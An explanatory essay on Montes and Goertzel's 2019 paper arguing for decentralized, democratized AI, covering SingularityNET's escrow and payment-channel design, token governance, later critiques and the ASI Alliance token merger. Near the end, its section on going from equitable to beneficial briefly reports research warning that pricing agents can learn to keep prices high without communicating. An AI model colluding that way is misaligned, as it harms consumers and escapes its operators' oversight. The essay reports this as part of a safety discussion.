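# Gabriel Axel Montes and Ben Goertzel on decentralized and democratized AI

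## Montes, Goertzel and the SingularityNET marketplace

In 2019 the neuroscientist Gabriel Axel Montes and the artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel published a five-page paper, "Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence", in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They argued that AI should develop in an open market instead of inside a few very large companies. Their case study was SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services that Goertzel co-founded in 2017. It runs partly on a blockchain, the kind of shared record-keeping system behind Bitcoin.

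### The two authors

Montes came to AI from neuroscience. His University of Newcastle profile, *Mr Gabriel Axel Montes*, dates from his time as a doctoral student in Australia and lists a bachelor's degree in neurobiology from the University of Florida and a master's in neuroscience and cognition from Utrecht University. His doctoral research examined agency (roughly, the sense of controlling one's own movements) in stroke patients with impaired arms, and whether mind-body practices might alter it. He also taught yoga and contemplative techniques internationally, and in a 2017 chapter he argued that people who design artificial minds should study the unusual states of consciousness that such practices can produce. He returned to the subject with Goertzel in a 2019 chapter.

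Montes and Goertzel had worked together on artificial general intelligence "as early as 2017", according to the biography on the California Institute for Human Science's *Gabriel Axel Montes, Ph.D* page, and they later co-wrote a book, *The Consciousness Explosion*. The same biography says Montes "led systems that translate cognitive frameworks into deployable AI products" at SingularityNET and at VERSES AI, a firm that sells software for prediction and decision-making under uncertainty. Neither that biography nor the very similar text in One Giant Leap's *Gabriel Axel Montes*, written for a speaking engagement in April 2026, gives a job title or dates for his work at SingularityNET, so it is unclear whether he was working there when he co-wrote a paper about it.

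His current positions are better documented, though again in his own biography. He is the founding director of a master's program in artificial general intelligence at the California Institute for Human Science, which the institute describes as the first accredited degree of its kind in the world. He also heads Neural Axis, the research and development firm he founded in 2011, where he has worked on, among other things, a patented technology for identifying people by their neural signals. He is a senior fellow at Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society. His work now centers on what he calls cognitive integrity, a view of what minds, AI, institutions and societies need to keep functioning coherently as they change.

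Goertzel is much better known than Montes. He was born in Brazil to American parents and lived in Hong Kong for a long time before moving to the Seattle area in 2020, according to TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel*. He leads the SingularityNET Foundation, the OpenCog Foundation (which develops an open-source AI framework) and the AGI Society, which runs an annual research conference. As chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, he led the software team behind Sophia, the humanoid robot that became a minor celebrity in 2017 when Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship. He co-founded SingularityNET with David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and Simone Giacomelli, a blockchain specialist.

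### AGI, blockchains and tokens

Goertzel's case for the marketplace rests on the distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. In 2017 he told Bitcoin Magazine, for its article *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, that SingularityNET was meant as a platform on which an AGI could emerge from many people and programs working together. He thought basic research on reasoning, learning and memory would still be necessary, and that the platform would let it have a rapid effect.

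A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, so that no single party can rewrite it. Bitcoin introduced the first one in 2009. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (Kersic and Turkanovic, 2024) recounts how Ethereum, the network on which SingularityNET began, extended the idea from payments to general computation. Ethereum did this with smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that carry out an agreed transaction automatically. Two strangers can put money into a smart contract without a bank or escrow agent and know in advance under what conditions it will pay out.

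A token is a tradable digital unit that people use to pay for a platform's services and often to vote on its rules. SingularityNET sold its first tokens in December 2017 to raise money to build its platform. It named the token AGI, which is also the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, and later replaced it with AGIX. According to The Innovator's *Will Blockchain Help Democratize And Improve AI?* (2017), early members could also benefit from holding tokens, which would gain value as the network's AI improved.

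Kersic and Turkanovic also distinguish distributed systems from decentralized ones. A company that trains one model across thousands of machines in several data centers has distributed the work, but it still owns the machines and directs the process. In a decentralized system, no single party is in control. SingularityNET was supposed to be both distributed and decentralized, but some parts of its design are much more decentralized than others.

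### From listing to payment

Suppose a developer has written a program that transcribes speech and wants to sell its use. She runs it on hardware she chooses, which can be a cloud server, a home computer, a phone or a robot, according to *SingularityNET*, a summary of the project and its white paper on the outside website Built on Cardano. Alongside it she runs a second program, the daemon, which SingularityNET describes in its developer wiki as a passthrough between the service and the outside world. The daemon handles interactions with the blockchain for her.

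She then enters her service in the registry, a smart contract that holds a public list of available services. The blockchain stores the basic entry, and IPFS, a file-sharing network outside the blockchain, stores supporting details such as the service's network address. A buyer can search the registry by organization, service name or tag, or browse a website built on it.

Even this list, about the simplest thing one could put on a blockchain, proved awkward in practice. *Built on Cardano* reports that the project was using a centralized version of the registry because querying Ethereum was slow and expensive. Anyone could write a service, but the shopping website, which buyers would ordinarily use, offered only services that had already passed some form of approval.

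After finding the transcription service, the buyer puts tokens into escrow, a smart contract that holds them until one side has a valid claim. The buyer sends an audio file with a signed promise of payment. The daemon checks the promise and passes the file to the program, which transcribes it on the developer's machine and returns the text. The developer can then present the signed promise to the escrow contract and collect the tokens.

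SingularityNET's AI models run off-chain, on ordinary computers, while the blockchain coordinates discovery, payment and reputation, as Mafrur (2025) describes in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a review of about ten similar projects. The models run off-chain because large models need far more computing power than a blockchain can supply. But this also limits what the blockchain can guarantee. If the developer secretly replaced her model with a cheaper and worse one, the escrow contract would still pay her the same amount.

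### Forty calls and one settlement

An AI service may cost a fraction of a cent per use, and a separate blockchain transaction for each use would be slow and could easily cost more than the service. SingularityNET addressed this with payment channels, in which two parties keep a running tab between themselves and settle it on the blockchain only when they choose. *Payment Channel (aka., State Channel)*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compares this to an electricity account, where the customer uses power all month and the company settles the total at the end.

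The project's technical document, *MultiPartyEscrow contract*, sets out the rules. In an invented example, a buyer opens a channel to the transcription service and locks up 10 tokens. Each call costs 0.1 token. With each call, the buyer sends a digitally signed message authorizing the provider to take the total owed so far, which is 0.1 token at the first call, 0.2 at the second, and so on. Each message replaces the one before it, so the provider only needs to keep the latest.

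| Event | On the blockchain? | Provider may claim | Remainder for buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer locks up 10 tokens | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Call 1 | No | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Call 2 | No | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Call 40 | No | 4 | 6 |
| Provider closes the channel | Yes | 4 paid out | 6 returned |

After the fortieth call, the provider sends the last message to the escrow contract. In a single transaction, the contract checks the buyer's signature, pays the provider 4 tokens and returns 6 to the buyer. The blockchain holds no record of the individual calls. In general, if the deposit is *V* and the price per call is *p*, then after *n* calls the provider can collect *np* and the buyer gets back *V* − *np*. Without adding funds, the buyer can keep making calls until *np* reaches *V*, which here happens at the hundredth call.

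The provider can take its 4 tokens without closing the channel, leaving the other 6 for further calls. The contract then raises a counter for the channel. Every signed message includes the counter's value, so the provider cannot cash an old message a second time. Both sides can carry on without waiting for the blockchain to confirm the change, which made the scheme workable even when Ethereum was very slow.

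The channel also has an expiry date, and the buyer cannot withdraw the deposit before then. After that date, the buyer can take back whatever is left in the channel, which protects the buyer if the provider disappears. But if the provider has forgotten to claim the 4 tokens it earned, the buyer can take those back too.

This part of the design is sound engineering for the problem it addresses. A provider can never take more than the buyer has signed for, and a buyer who receives a useless answer can stop after losing 0.1 token. SingularityNET's code repository lists addresses for the registry and the escrow contract on Ethereum's main network, so the developers built and deployed this part. Deployment alone does not show how much trade it attracted.

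### Ratings, and services that hire services

The escrow contract cannot judge a transcription, so the design relies on buyers to judge quality by rating the services they use. According to Built on Cardano, a developer with poor ratings would find it harder to do business on the platform and, if the ratings fell far enough, would lose the right to vote on how it was run. The plan in the white paper gave reputation an even larger role, as a basis for agreement among the network's participants, under the name "proof-of-reputation".

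An AI agent, the project's term for an AI service on the network, could also be a customer. The 2017 draft white paper, parts of which Goertzel shared with Bitcoin Magazine, described agents that could "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility". In another invented example, a service that produces English summaries of Japanese lectures might hire one agent to transcribe the audio and another to translate the transcript, then write the summary itself. It would pay both agents out of its own customer's fee, and the same smart contracts would handle every payment. A robot could also buy abilities that its own small computer lacked.

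Goertzel's main aim for SingularityNET was for AI programs to find, hire and pay one another. He expected this to produce networks of agents with an intelligence that none of them had separately. Renting out programs one at a time was a service that large cloud companies already offered on a bigger scale. The payment system makes it possible for programs to hire one another, but the argument that general intelligence would result has to come from Goertzel's wider theory of AGI.

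The founders also wanted part of the network's capacity to go to good causes. According to Built on Cardano's summary, the project would set aside a percentage of tokens for this purpose. Voters would receive "benefit votes" each month to nominate and choose worthwhile tasks, such as research into curing a disease. Any agent that could do the work and had a high enough rating could then earn the reserved tokens by doing it.

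### Who votes on what

The founders' stated aim was a network that its participants would eventually govern. In its second white paper SingularityNET (2019) repeated the principle behind this, that the benefits of AI should be shared by all and not go only to a few powerful institutions. Control was to pass to token holders by degrees, on a timetable that SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a review of the project's governance from 2024, reproduces:

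| Period | What token holders vote on | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Minor changes | 51% |
| Years 3 and 4 | Major changes | 51% |
| Year 5 | Major changes | 65% |

The rule was one token, one vote. *Built on Cardano* adds that votes would count only if the voter's reputation was above a set minimum. This is compatible with the timetable if reputation decided who could vote and tokens decided how much each vote weighed. Either way, a voter with a thousand tokens would have a thousand times the say of a voter with one. The higher threshold in the fifth year protects minorities only in that holders of just over 35% of the votes cast could block a major change, and those votes might all belong to one investor.

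The larger limit on the voters' power was the Foundation, which built the network and managed it day to day. In the scheme Built on Cardano describes, every change that voters approved also needed the Foundation's consent. The *Blueprint* shows that the Foundation still had firm control five years after the second white paper. It alone could start a vote, and it decided which digital wallets qualified and what form the voting took. The *Blueprint* distinguishes community input from community rights, and notes that token holders could accept or reject a finished proposal but had no right to help write one or to put forward their own.

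They were not neutral, since the project's elected Supervisory Council had publicly opposed the Foundation over a token merger that spring. On the other hand, one of the four main writers worked for the Foundation, and the restrictions they describe are procedural matters that the Foundation could easily have corrected. The Council's own democratic credentials were modest, since fewer than 100 people had voted in the election that chose it.

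## The 2019 argument for an open market in AI

Montes and Goertzel (2019), in *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, make four claims about the AI industry and draw two conclusions from them. Put as premises and conclusions, the argument in their abstract is:

- Premise 1: A few very large companies dominate AI, and they focus on the interests of their own stakeholders.
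- Premise 2: Businesses everywhere need AI services, but many lack the capital to develop their own.
- Premise 3: Independent AI developers lack visibility and a source of income.
- Premise 4: AI systems lack common standards for working together, which holds back what AI can do.
- Conclusion 1: An open market for AI, run on a blockchain with no central owner, would make the development of AI and AGI more equitable.
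- Conclusion 2: The same market would let AIs coordinate their actions, which would speed the growth of AGI that is both highly capable and beneficial.

The claims about companies, customers and developers concern whether an open market would be more equitable, and the claim about standards concerns capability. None of the four is about how an AGI would treat people, so the word "beneficial" needs separate support.

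The case study was Goertzel's own project, SingularityNET, as Montes and Goertzel disclose in the abstract, where they call it "a watershed project being developed by Ben Goertzel and colleagues". A founder can explain better than anyone how he wants a system to work, but Goertzel had an obvious interest in its success, and "watershed" was generous for a platform he was still building. The case could illustrate the features of an open market, but it could not yet show that such a market makes AI fairer, let alone that it makes AGI safer.

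### How the premises have held up

The claim that a few companies dominate AI has held up well. According to *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a proposal for training models across networks of smaller computers, AI production still depends on concentrated computing power, cloud services, specialized chips, data, talent and routes to market. But developers need most of these before they have a finished service to sell. A developer who sells transcription on SingularityNET still has to get hardware, quite possibly from one of the large cloud companies. A marketplace can help a small developer find customers, but it does not give her the means to train a large model. BlockTrain aims to address the hardware problem by splitting training into pieces that consumer machines can handle.

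The complaint that these companies focus on their stakeholders is harder to assess. "Stakeholders" usually includes customers and employees as well as shareholders, so a company that served all of them might serve a great many people. If Montes and Goertzel meant mainly shareholders, the complaint is a familiar one about profit and the public interest, and its strength depends on where the two conflict.

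The premise about businesses conflates building AI with having it. A firm that cannot afford to develop a model can often rent one. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, list tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that let people build models for their own needs without writing code, though they add that companies generally charge for their more powerful products. The need for affordable AI is a reason to have a market, but it does not show that the market should be decentralized.

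Independent developers have found ways to get noticed without a blockchain. Seger and colleagues describe BigScience, a project that the startup Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded. Over a year, more than 1,000 volunteer developers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. However, they were volunteers, and recognition does not provide an income, which is the main thing a marketplace could offer independent developers.

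The premise about standards is now the most dated. In 2017, SingularityNET was developing its own standards to help AI services find and work with one another, as Bitcoin Magazine reported. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes one result, AI-DSL, a formal language for specifying what an AI program does so that other programs can use it without human help. Since then, large AI companies have introduced their own standards. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, identifies Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol as the infrastructure connecting networks of AI agents. Common standards did matter, as Montes and Goertzel thought, but centralized companies could supply them too.

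### Distributed, decentralized and democratized

The three words in the title are easy to confuse, and the argument depends on which of them apply to a system. A distributed system is spread over many machines, a decentralized one is under no single party's control, and a democratized one is open to wide participation and gives participants a real say. These definitions were added to help the reader and do not come from Montes and Goertzel.

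A network might run on servers in 50 cities, have no single owner, and let its 1,000 token holders vote on its rules, with ten of them holding 60% of the votes. This network is distributed, and it is decentralized in the limited sense that no one person or company controls it. But it is hardly democratized. The ten large holders average 6% of the votes each, while the other 990 average about 0.04%, roughly 150 times less. If the ten agree, they can pass anything that needs a simple majority. Under the 65% threshold that SingularityNET planned for its fifth year, they would need another five percentage points from the rest, but the rest could not pass anything that all ten opposed.

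Even specialists disagree on what "decentralized" means. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, argue that the word has a clear meaning only when applied to something specific, such as ownership or authority. Their example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. Researchers often call this decentralized because the data stay on the devices, although every update passes through one server that coordinates the process.

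The 2019 argument has the same ambiguity. SingularityNET's sellers could run their programs on machines they chose, while the Foundation kept a veto over changes to the platform. Whether "decentralizing AI" will make it fairer therefore depends on what the project is decentralizing. Spreading out the machines might make a service harder to shut down, but it would not give a small developer more influence over the rules.

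### Who gains from an open market

Fairness has several parts too. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that people mean by democratizing AI, and SingularityNET's design did better on some than on others:

| Area | Meaning | SingularityNET's design |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Anyone with tokens can buy a service |
| Development | More people can help build AI | Anyone can register a service, though the shopping website lists only approved ones |
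| Profits | More people share in the proceeds | Independent sellers earn fees, and some tokens go to good causes |
| Governance | More people decide how others build, use and share AI | One token carries one vote, and the Foundation must consent |

The case for a more equitable market is reasonable for use, development and profits. A developer in a country with few technology employers could sell to customers anywhere, and a small business could compare many suppliers. How much either would gain depends on whether buyers and sellers join. The design is weakest on governance, where a person's say depends on how many tokens they can afford.

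An ordinary company could run an open market for AI services, so none of this yet explains why the market needs a blockchain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys economic research that offers a better reason than any in the abstract. Suppose a platform's owner can decide how many advertisements users see. The owner will choose the most profitable number, and users have little reason to believe a promise to show fewer, because the owner can break it later. If the owner hands the decision to the users in a way that anyone can verify, the promise becomes credible. The owner may even earn more, since people are more willing to join a platform they can trust.

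This reasoning also applies to a market for AI. A company could attract developers with low fees and raise them once the developers had nowhere else to go. A smart contract with fixed terms could prevent that. The same survey calls this kind of arrangement a "monopoly without a monopolist", in which everyone trades in one place but no single party controls the trading. This is a good argument for decentralized markets in general, but it supports SingularityNET only to the extent that the Foundation gave up control. A promise that the Foundation could overrule is not much more credible than an ordinary company's.

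### From cooperating programs to AGI

The other conclusion starts from the claim that AIs able to coordinate would develop into AGI sooner. Tomašev and colleagues cite Montes and Goertzel when they suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent alone. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and passes parts of the work to others. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The first then assembles the report, which no single agent could have produced.

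Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect such networks. The most powerful general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates demand for specialists. This resembles the reasoning behind SingularityNET, where one service could hire another. But a team of AI agents that can write financial reports is still a long way from AGI, and Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a hypothesis. They don't expect it to be beneficial by default. They worry that it could emerge without anyone recognizing it and want safeguards in place beforehand.

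According to *PredictChain* (Pisano, Patterson and Seneviratne, 2023), a proposal for another AI marketplace, the 2019 paper also argues that if a handful of technology companies develop AGI, only a few thousand people will train it. The AGI could then inherit their bias and miss important data from outside their organizations.

The worry about bias is the stronger half of this argument. In 2021 Goertzel wrote that the unethical judgments of existing models come mainly from choices people make when preparing the data and setting up the training, and that companies have generally corrected problems only after the public noticed them. The worry about missing data is weaker because a company's employees collect most of its training data from a far larger public. Their influence lies mostly in what they select and how they use it.

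More trainers would help only if their biases differed. Suppose each contributor's judgment is off by *b* + *e*, where *b* is a bias they all share and *e* is an individual error that averages out to zero across them. As the number of contributors grows, the error in their average judgment approaches *b*. Ten thousand developers who all came to a network through cryptocurrency might share much of their bias. A marketplace also doesn't average their judgments, because each seller trains her own program and each buyer picks one. The most popular services would therefore have the most influence.

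### Goertzel's fuller case for safety

In two later papers, which Montes did not co-write, Goertzel explains more fully why decentralization might make AGI safer.

In the 2021 paper, Goertzel expects the first human-level AGI to come from a combination of many AI components, including some built for narrow practical purposes. If so, the ethics of those narrow systems could affect the ethics of the AGI. He is not encouraged by the work of the best-funded teams, which he sums up as "selling, killing, spying and gambling". In his account, ethical development starts with erratic empathy, passes through convention and reasoned principle, and ends in a reflective stage, where a mind can revise even its deepest moral beliefs. To reach that stage, a system needs freedom to experiment and examine itself, and he doubts that one built to pursue a company's or an army's goals without question would have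 that freedom.

Goertzel had argued with Joel Pitt in 2012 that the benefits of open-source AGI outweighed the risks, but he came to think that publishing the source code would not be enough to solve this problem. An AGI would get much of its ability from data and experience, so a company could take open code, run it on private data and keep control of the result. He therefore wanted the running system and its data to be spread across networks that different parties own. SingularityNET, he wrote, rests on the "hypothesis" that a democratic, decentralized basis makes advanced ethical systems more likely. He left the defense of that hypothesis to other work.

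*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduces the AGI software that Goertzel's team was building. In it, Goertzel also argues that decentralized infrastructure lowers the odds that any single party will gain autocratic power over AGI. He thinks a good outcome is less likely if the leaders of one company or nation control the first powerful AGIs than if a broader range of people do, partly because power corrupts. As models for running AGI, he prefers the internet and the Linux operating system to the centralized systems of American and Chinese technology companies.

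The argument about power is the best part of Goertzel's case, because it does not depend on any theory of how machines acquire ethics. His examples, Linux and the internet, support it less than he suggests, since the large technology companies use both and still came to dominate the services built on them. Hyperon has a similar weakness. Its code is open, and Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that it can "operate perfectly well" on centralized server farms without the blockchain tools, so a company that wanted sole control of an AGI based on Hyperon could deploy it that way.

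Goertzel also grew more cautious. In 2019 he and Montes wrote that decentralized infrastructure "will" do a great deal to help beneficial AGI evolve. In 2021 he called the link to ethics a hypothesis. By 2023 he expected no strong guarantees about the consequences of AGI, and he valued decentralized infrastructure "if deployed and utilized correctly", though meeting that condition is most of the difficulty.

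### From equitable to beneficial

A market could treat buyers and developers fairly and still produce an AGI that harms people. Montes and Goertzel need several assumptions beyond their four premises to get from "equitable" to "beneficial".

Seger and colleagues deny that AI tools always need wide access to do more good than harm, citing drug discovery as an example. Only a fairly small group, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would benefit greatly from direct access to an AI tool that finds new drugs, but others could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. It might be fairer to restrict the tool and share the medicines. If the public preferred that, democratic governance would require less open access.

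The people who take part would also have to represent the people whom AGI would affect. Seger and colleagues note that participants in open processes are generally self-selected, which gives their decisions only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. They describe an alternative in which organizers choose a representative sample of the population by lot and give its members access to experts. Token voting is further from this model than an ordinary public meeting is, because it weights the votes of a self-selected group by how many tokens each member holds.

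*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a broader political criticism of the field. It argues that grand promises about AGI lie too far in the future to check, and that they help investors and technologists push democratic oversight aside. Goertzel at least wants to spread control, but he too puts little faith in governments. In 2021 he doubted that they could restrict AGI development to an approved elite, given how badly the world had done at banning nuclear weapons. He proposes instead a network that its participants govern, in which outsiders would have no vote.

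The market would also have to reward good behavior. SingularityNET's founders wanted it to favor "beneficial players", in Bitcoin Magazine's phrase, and they planned ratings and a reserve of tokens for good causes. But ratings mostly record whether buyers were satisfied, and a service that wrote convincing fake reviews might satisfy its buyers while misleading other people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, and taxes on agents that harm others. It is not obvious who would have the authority to issue the certificates and collect the taxes in a market with no one in charge.

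Finally, the argument requires that agents that are good individually also form a good system. Goertzel finds it intuitive that early AGI systems would become more compassionate if people put them to work in healthcare, education, science and art. That may be right, but it is a guess about how machine minds develop, and it would apply just as well to a hospital system that one company owned. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of agents can behave harmfully in ways that nobody could predict from the individual agents. For example, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating with each other.

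## How the paper was received and how the marketplace fared

EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed 16 citations of Montes and Goertzel's paper in August 2025. That is a modest number for a six-year-old paper, though an economics index probably misses some computer science, where much of the work on decentralized AI appears. Several later papers cite it in support of decentralizing AI, and there appears to be no direct rebuttal. But the papers that cite it mostly take its claims as a starting point rather than testing them.

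### Two papers that build on it

Pisano and colleagues, computer scientists at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, repeat the 2019 paper's complaint about large technology companies and propose their own market, PredictChain. Its users can upload a dataset, pay to train a model on it, or pay to query someone else's trained model. A program called an oracle, which runs outside the blockchain, detects these requests, carries them out and sends out the rewards. Users choose from four ready-made types of neural network.

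PredictChain pays for measured quality, which SingularityNET's escrow contract cannot do. The reward for training a model is the model's accuracy times a multiplier that the oracle sets. If the multiplier is 10 ALGO (the currency of the Algorand blockchain), a model with an accuracy of 0.7 earns its trainer 7 ALGO. This works for predictions, which the oracle can compare with what happened, but not for a summary or a translation with no single right answer. This scheme also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the oracle. Pisano and colleagues hope that many oracles will compete, with their pricing records open to inspection on the blockchain.

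Unlike SingularityNET, PredictChain has no token of its own. Pisano and colleagues did not want users to pay into "yet another token" and hope it kept its value. They also thought doing without one would make it harder for founders to run off with investors' money. PredictChain uses ALGO, whose price also moves, so its users would still face some of the same risk. Pisano and colleagues agreed with Montes and Goertzel about the problem but rejected a central part of SingularityNET's solution.

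Zhang, Ma and colleagues also cite the paper in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem* (July 2026), a survey of innovation ecosystems, the networks of companies, universities and governments that develop new technology together. They cite it once for the claim that a few dominant companies can stifle everyone else, and again for the hope that blockchains will make development more equitable. They recommend decentralization mainly for mature ecosystems, and they think central management helps younger ones pool resources and set common standards. SingularityNET's plan to hand over control gradually followed similar logic, but on a fixed schedule that didn't depend on the market's growth.

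Zhang and colleagues also list drawbacks. Information that arrives late or in different forms can cause conflicts, participants and the system's managers may want different things, and a flaw in the code that governs the system could do serious damage. Their case study is a medical company, Owkin, so it doesn't show whether an open market on a blockchain would work.

### Mafrur's review of the case study

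The nearest thing to an independent check comes from Mafrur, who cites the 2019 paper for the potential of a blockchain marketplace to democratize AI and then examines SingularityNET alongside nine similar projects. Mafrur asks whether they provide real decentralization or only the appearance of it. Much depends on where the AI runs:

| Where the AI runs | Projects |
|---|---|
| Off-chain | SingularityNET, Render, Bittensor, Ocean Protocol, Numerai, DeepBrain Chain, Artificial Liquid Intelligence |
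| Partly on a blockchain | Fetch.ai, Story |
| On a blockchain | Cortex |

Cortex lets smart contracts call AI models directly, but few people have adopted it. SingularityNET's services run on external servers, so it decentralizes the buying and selling of AI much more than the AI itself. That is a problem for the 2019 argument, which started from the concern that a few companies dominate the technology itself. Mafrur adds that decentralized networks have far less computing power than the large companies and use it less efficiently, so they are poorly placed to train a competing model.

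Buyers also cannot verify which model a seller ran, and escrow and ratings only reduce the risk of fraud. This matters most for the claim that cooperating programs would grow into AGI. If each service independently works properly 95% of the time, a task that passes through ten services will go right at every step only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A person who buys a transcript can at least read it, but a program that calls nine others may be unable to detect a faulty one.

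Large companies have the same problem. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, that a centralized provider could charge for its best model and secretly run a cheaper one. A buyer would have to trust the company's reputation or its contract. A blockchain is supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary, but SingularityNET's does so only for the payment.

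Mafrur also finds that usage of SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol is "modest". Developers hesitate to offer services where there are few buyers, and buyers see little reason to come until there are services worth buying. Customers must also manage a digital wallet and acquire tokens before they can buy anything. Mafrur gives no figures to support the word "modest" and elsewhere describes SingularityNET's adoption as gradual but steadily growing, so it is hard to say how small the market was. If it was small, it gave the independent developers in the 2019 paper little of the visibility and income they needed.

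Many of the marketplace's services duplicate what people can get elsewhere, which weakens the case for equity more than any other finding. Hugging Face, which coordinated the BLOOM project, hosts a large public collection of models, and many leading models are free. The big cloud companies also have free tiers, while blockchain overheads can make a service more expensive. A small business that cannot afford to develop AI would have little reason to choose a decentralized service if it could get the same thing more cheaply from an ordinary website.

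### Benefits and possible remedies

Mafrur grants that blockchains can make payments easy to audit, make a service harder to censor, and reward people for contributing. The most promising use may be training on private data. Ocean Protocol, a data marketplace, has a method called compute-to-data, which sends the model to where the data is stored. A hospital could use it to let outside developers train a model on patients' records without giving them copies. That would give buyers a service they cannot easily find elsewhere, which most of these projects fail to do.

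Mafrur discusses several remedies for the problem of verification. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which the seller sends with the answer to show mathematically that a particular model produced it from a particular input. A smart contract could check the proof before paying, but in 2025 the method was practical only for small models. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that certifies which program it ran. Buyers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller, which is awkward for a project meant to reduce dependence on large companies. A network could also give the same job to several computers and accept the answer they agree on, but using three computers costs roughly three times as much as using one.

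An approach that needs less computation is to assume that an answer is correct unless someone challenges it. Lui and colleagues describe this as faster than a zero-knowledge proof but less secure. Proof that the right model ran doesn't show that its answer is good, so if the model is bad at Japanese, the buyer will still receive a bad translation.

Mafrur's suggestions for governance include combining token votes with expert advice, capping rewards, and "quadratic staking", meant to limit the power of large holders. In the usual quadratic scheme, influence grows with the square root of a person's tokens, so a holder of 1,000 tokens would have about 32 times the influence of someone with one token, instead of 1,000 times. But the large holder could regain the full 1,000 by splitting the tokens among 1,000 digital wallets, so the platform would need some way to tell who owned each wallet. Mafrur's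 suggestions would improve on one token, one vote, if SingularityNET's managers were willing to adopt them.

### The token merger and the ASI Alliance

SingularityNET instead sought scale by joining Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in March 2024 to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), Fetch.ai ran a blockchain on which businesses could deploy AI agents, and each of the three platforms required customers to pay in its own token. The partners planned to replace these with a single token, ASI, that would work across the Alliance. In their announcement, *Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol unite to create the Superintelligence Alliance*, they put the combined value at $7.5 billion, spread over 2.631 billion tokens, which works out to about $2.85 a token.

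In practice, the Alliance merged SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN into Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* (2025). The Alliance adopted the ASI name without creating a new smart contract, and most exchanges kept calling the token FET. Holders could convert at fixed rates or keep their old tokens. CUDOS, a network that rents out computing power, joined in September 2024.

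The Ocean Protocol Foundation left the Alliance in October 2025, effective immediately. By then holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN into FET. The Foundation said it wanted control over its own funding and token, and planned to use some profits from its technology to buy back OCEAN and destroy it. Hayes (2026), in *Beyond the Token Merger*, gives a less friendly account, in which Ocean accused Fetch.ai of pressing it to convert its whole treasury and complained that the Alliance was slow and cared more about show than products. The article appears to be machine-written and calls for some caution. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed Ocean's claims.

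Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping $120 million in Fetch.ai tokens* (2025) reports an analysis by Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain transactions. The firm said that Ocean had converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET, and that nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, had then gone to the exchange Binance or to a private broker. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of making unauthorized transfers and offered a $250,000 bounty for information. These are allegations by one side in a dispute, but they show that a few organizations held enough tokens to matter a great deal to everyone else.

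At $120 million for 270 million tokens, each FET was worth roughly 44 cents, about 84% less than when the partners announced the merger. As Pisano and colleagues had feared, a developer who had kept her earnings in tokens throughout would have lost most of their value, however good her service was.

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS remain in the ASI Alliance, according to its *Team* page, which lists Goertzel as chief executive of both the Alliance and SingularityNET. The Alliance says that under its governance system "all decisions flow through FET voting", while each member also keeps its own process. It is hard to see how both can be fully true. Ocean's foundation left by withdrawing its directors and resigning, which suggests that the member organizations still made the most important decisions.

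### Usage in 2025 and 2026

SingularityNET now does much more than run a marketplace. It supplies the AI software for ASI:Cloud, a service that rents out CUDOS's computing power and has left its test phase, according to an Alliance press release in The Defiant, *ASI:Cloud exits beta and starts delivering enterprise-grade AI workloads*. The Alliance is also building its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, whose smart contracts will use MeTTa, the programming language that Goertzel's team developed for AGI. According to Hayes, ASI:Chain was still at the DevNet stage in July 2026, when developers try out a network before the public relies on it. Developers there use test tokens, according to a press release in DL News.

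The available usage figures are mostly for Fetch.ai. Hayes reports that its network handled more than 34 million transactions in 2025, or roughly one per second, but a transaction may be a transfer of tokens between two investors that has nothing to do with AI. Hayes also reports that holders had staked about 557 million FET, meaning they had locked the tokens up to help secure the network. Staking shows some commitment to the token, but it is weak evidence that anyone is buying AI services.

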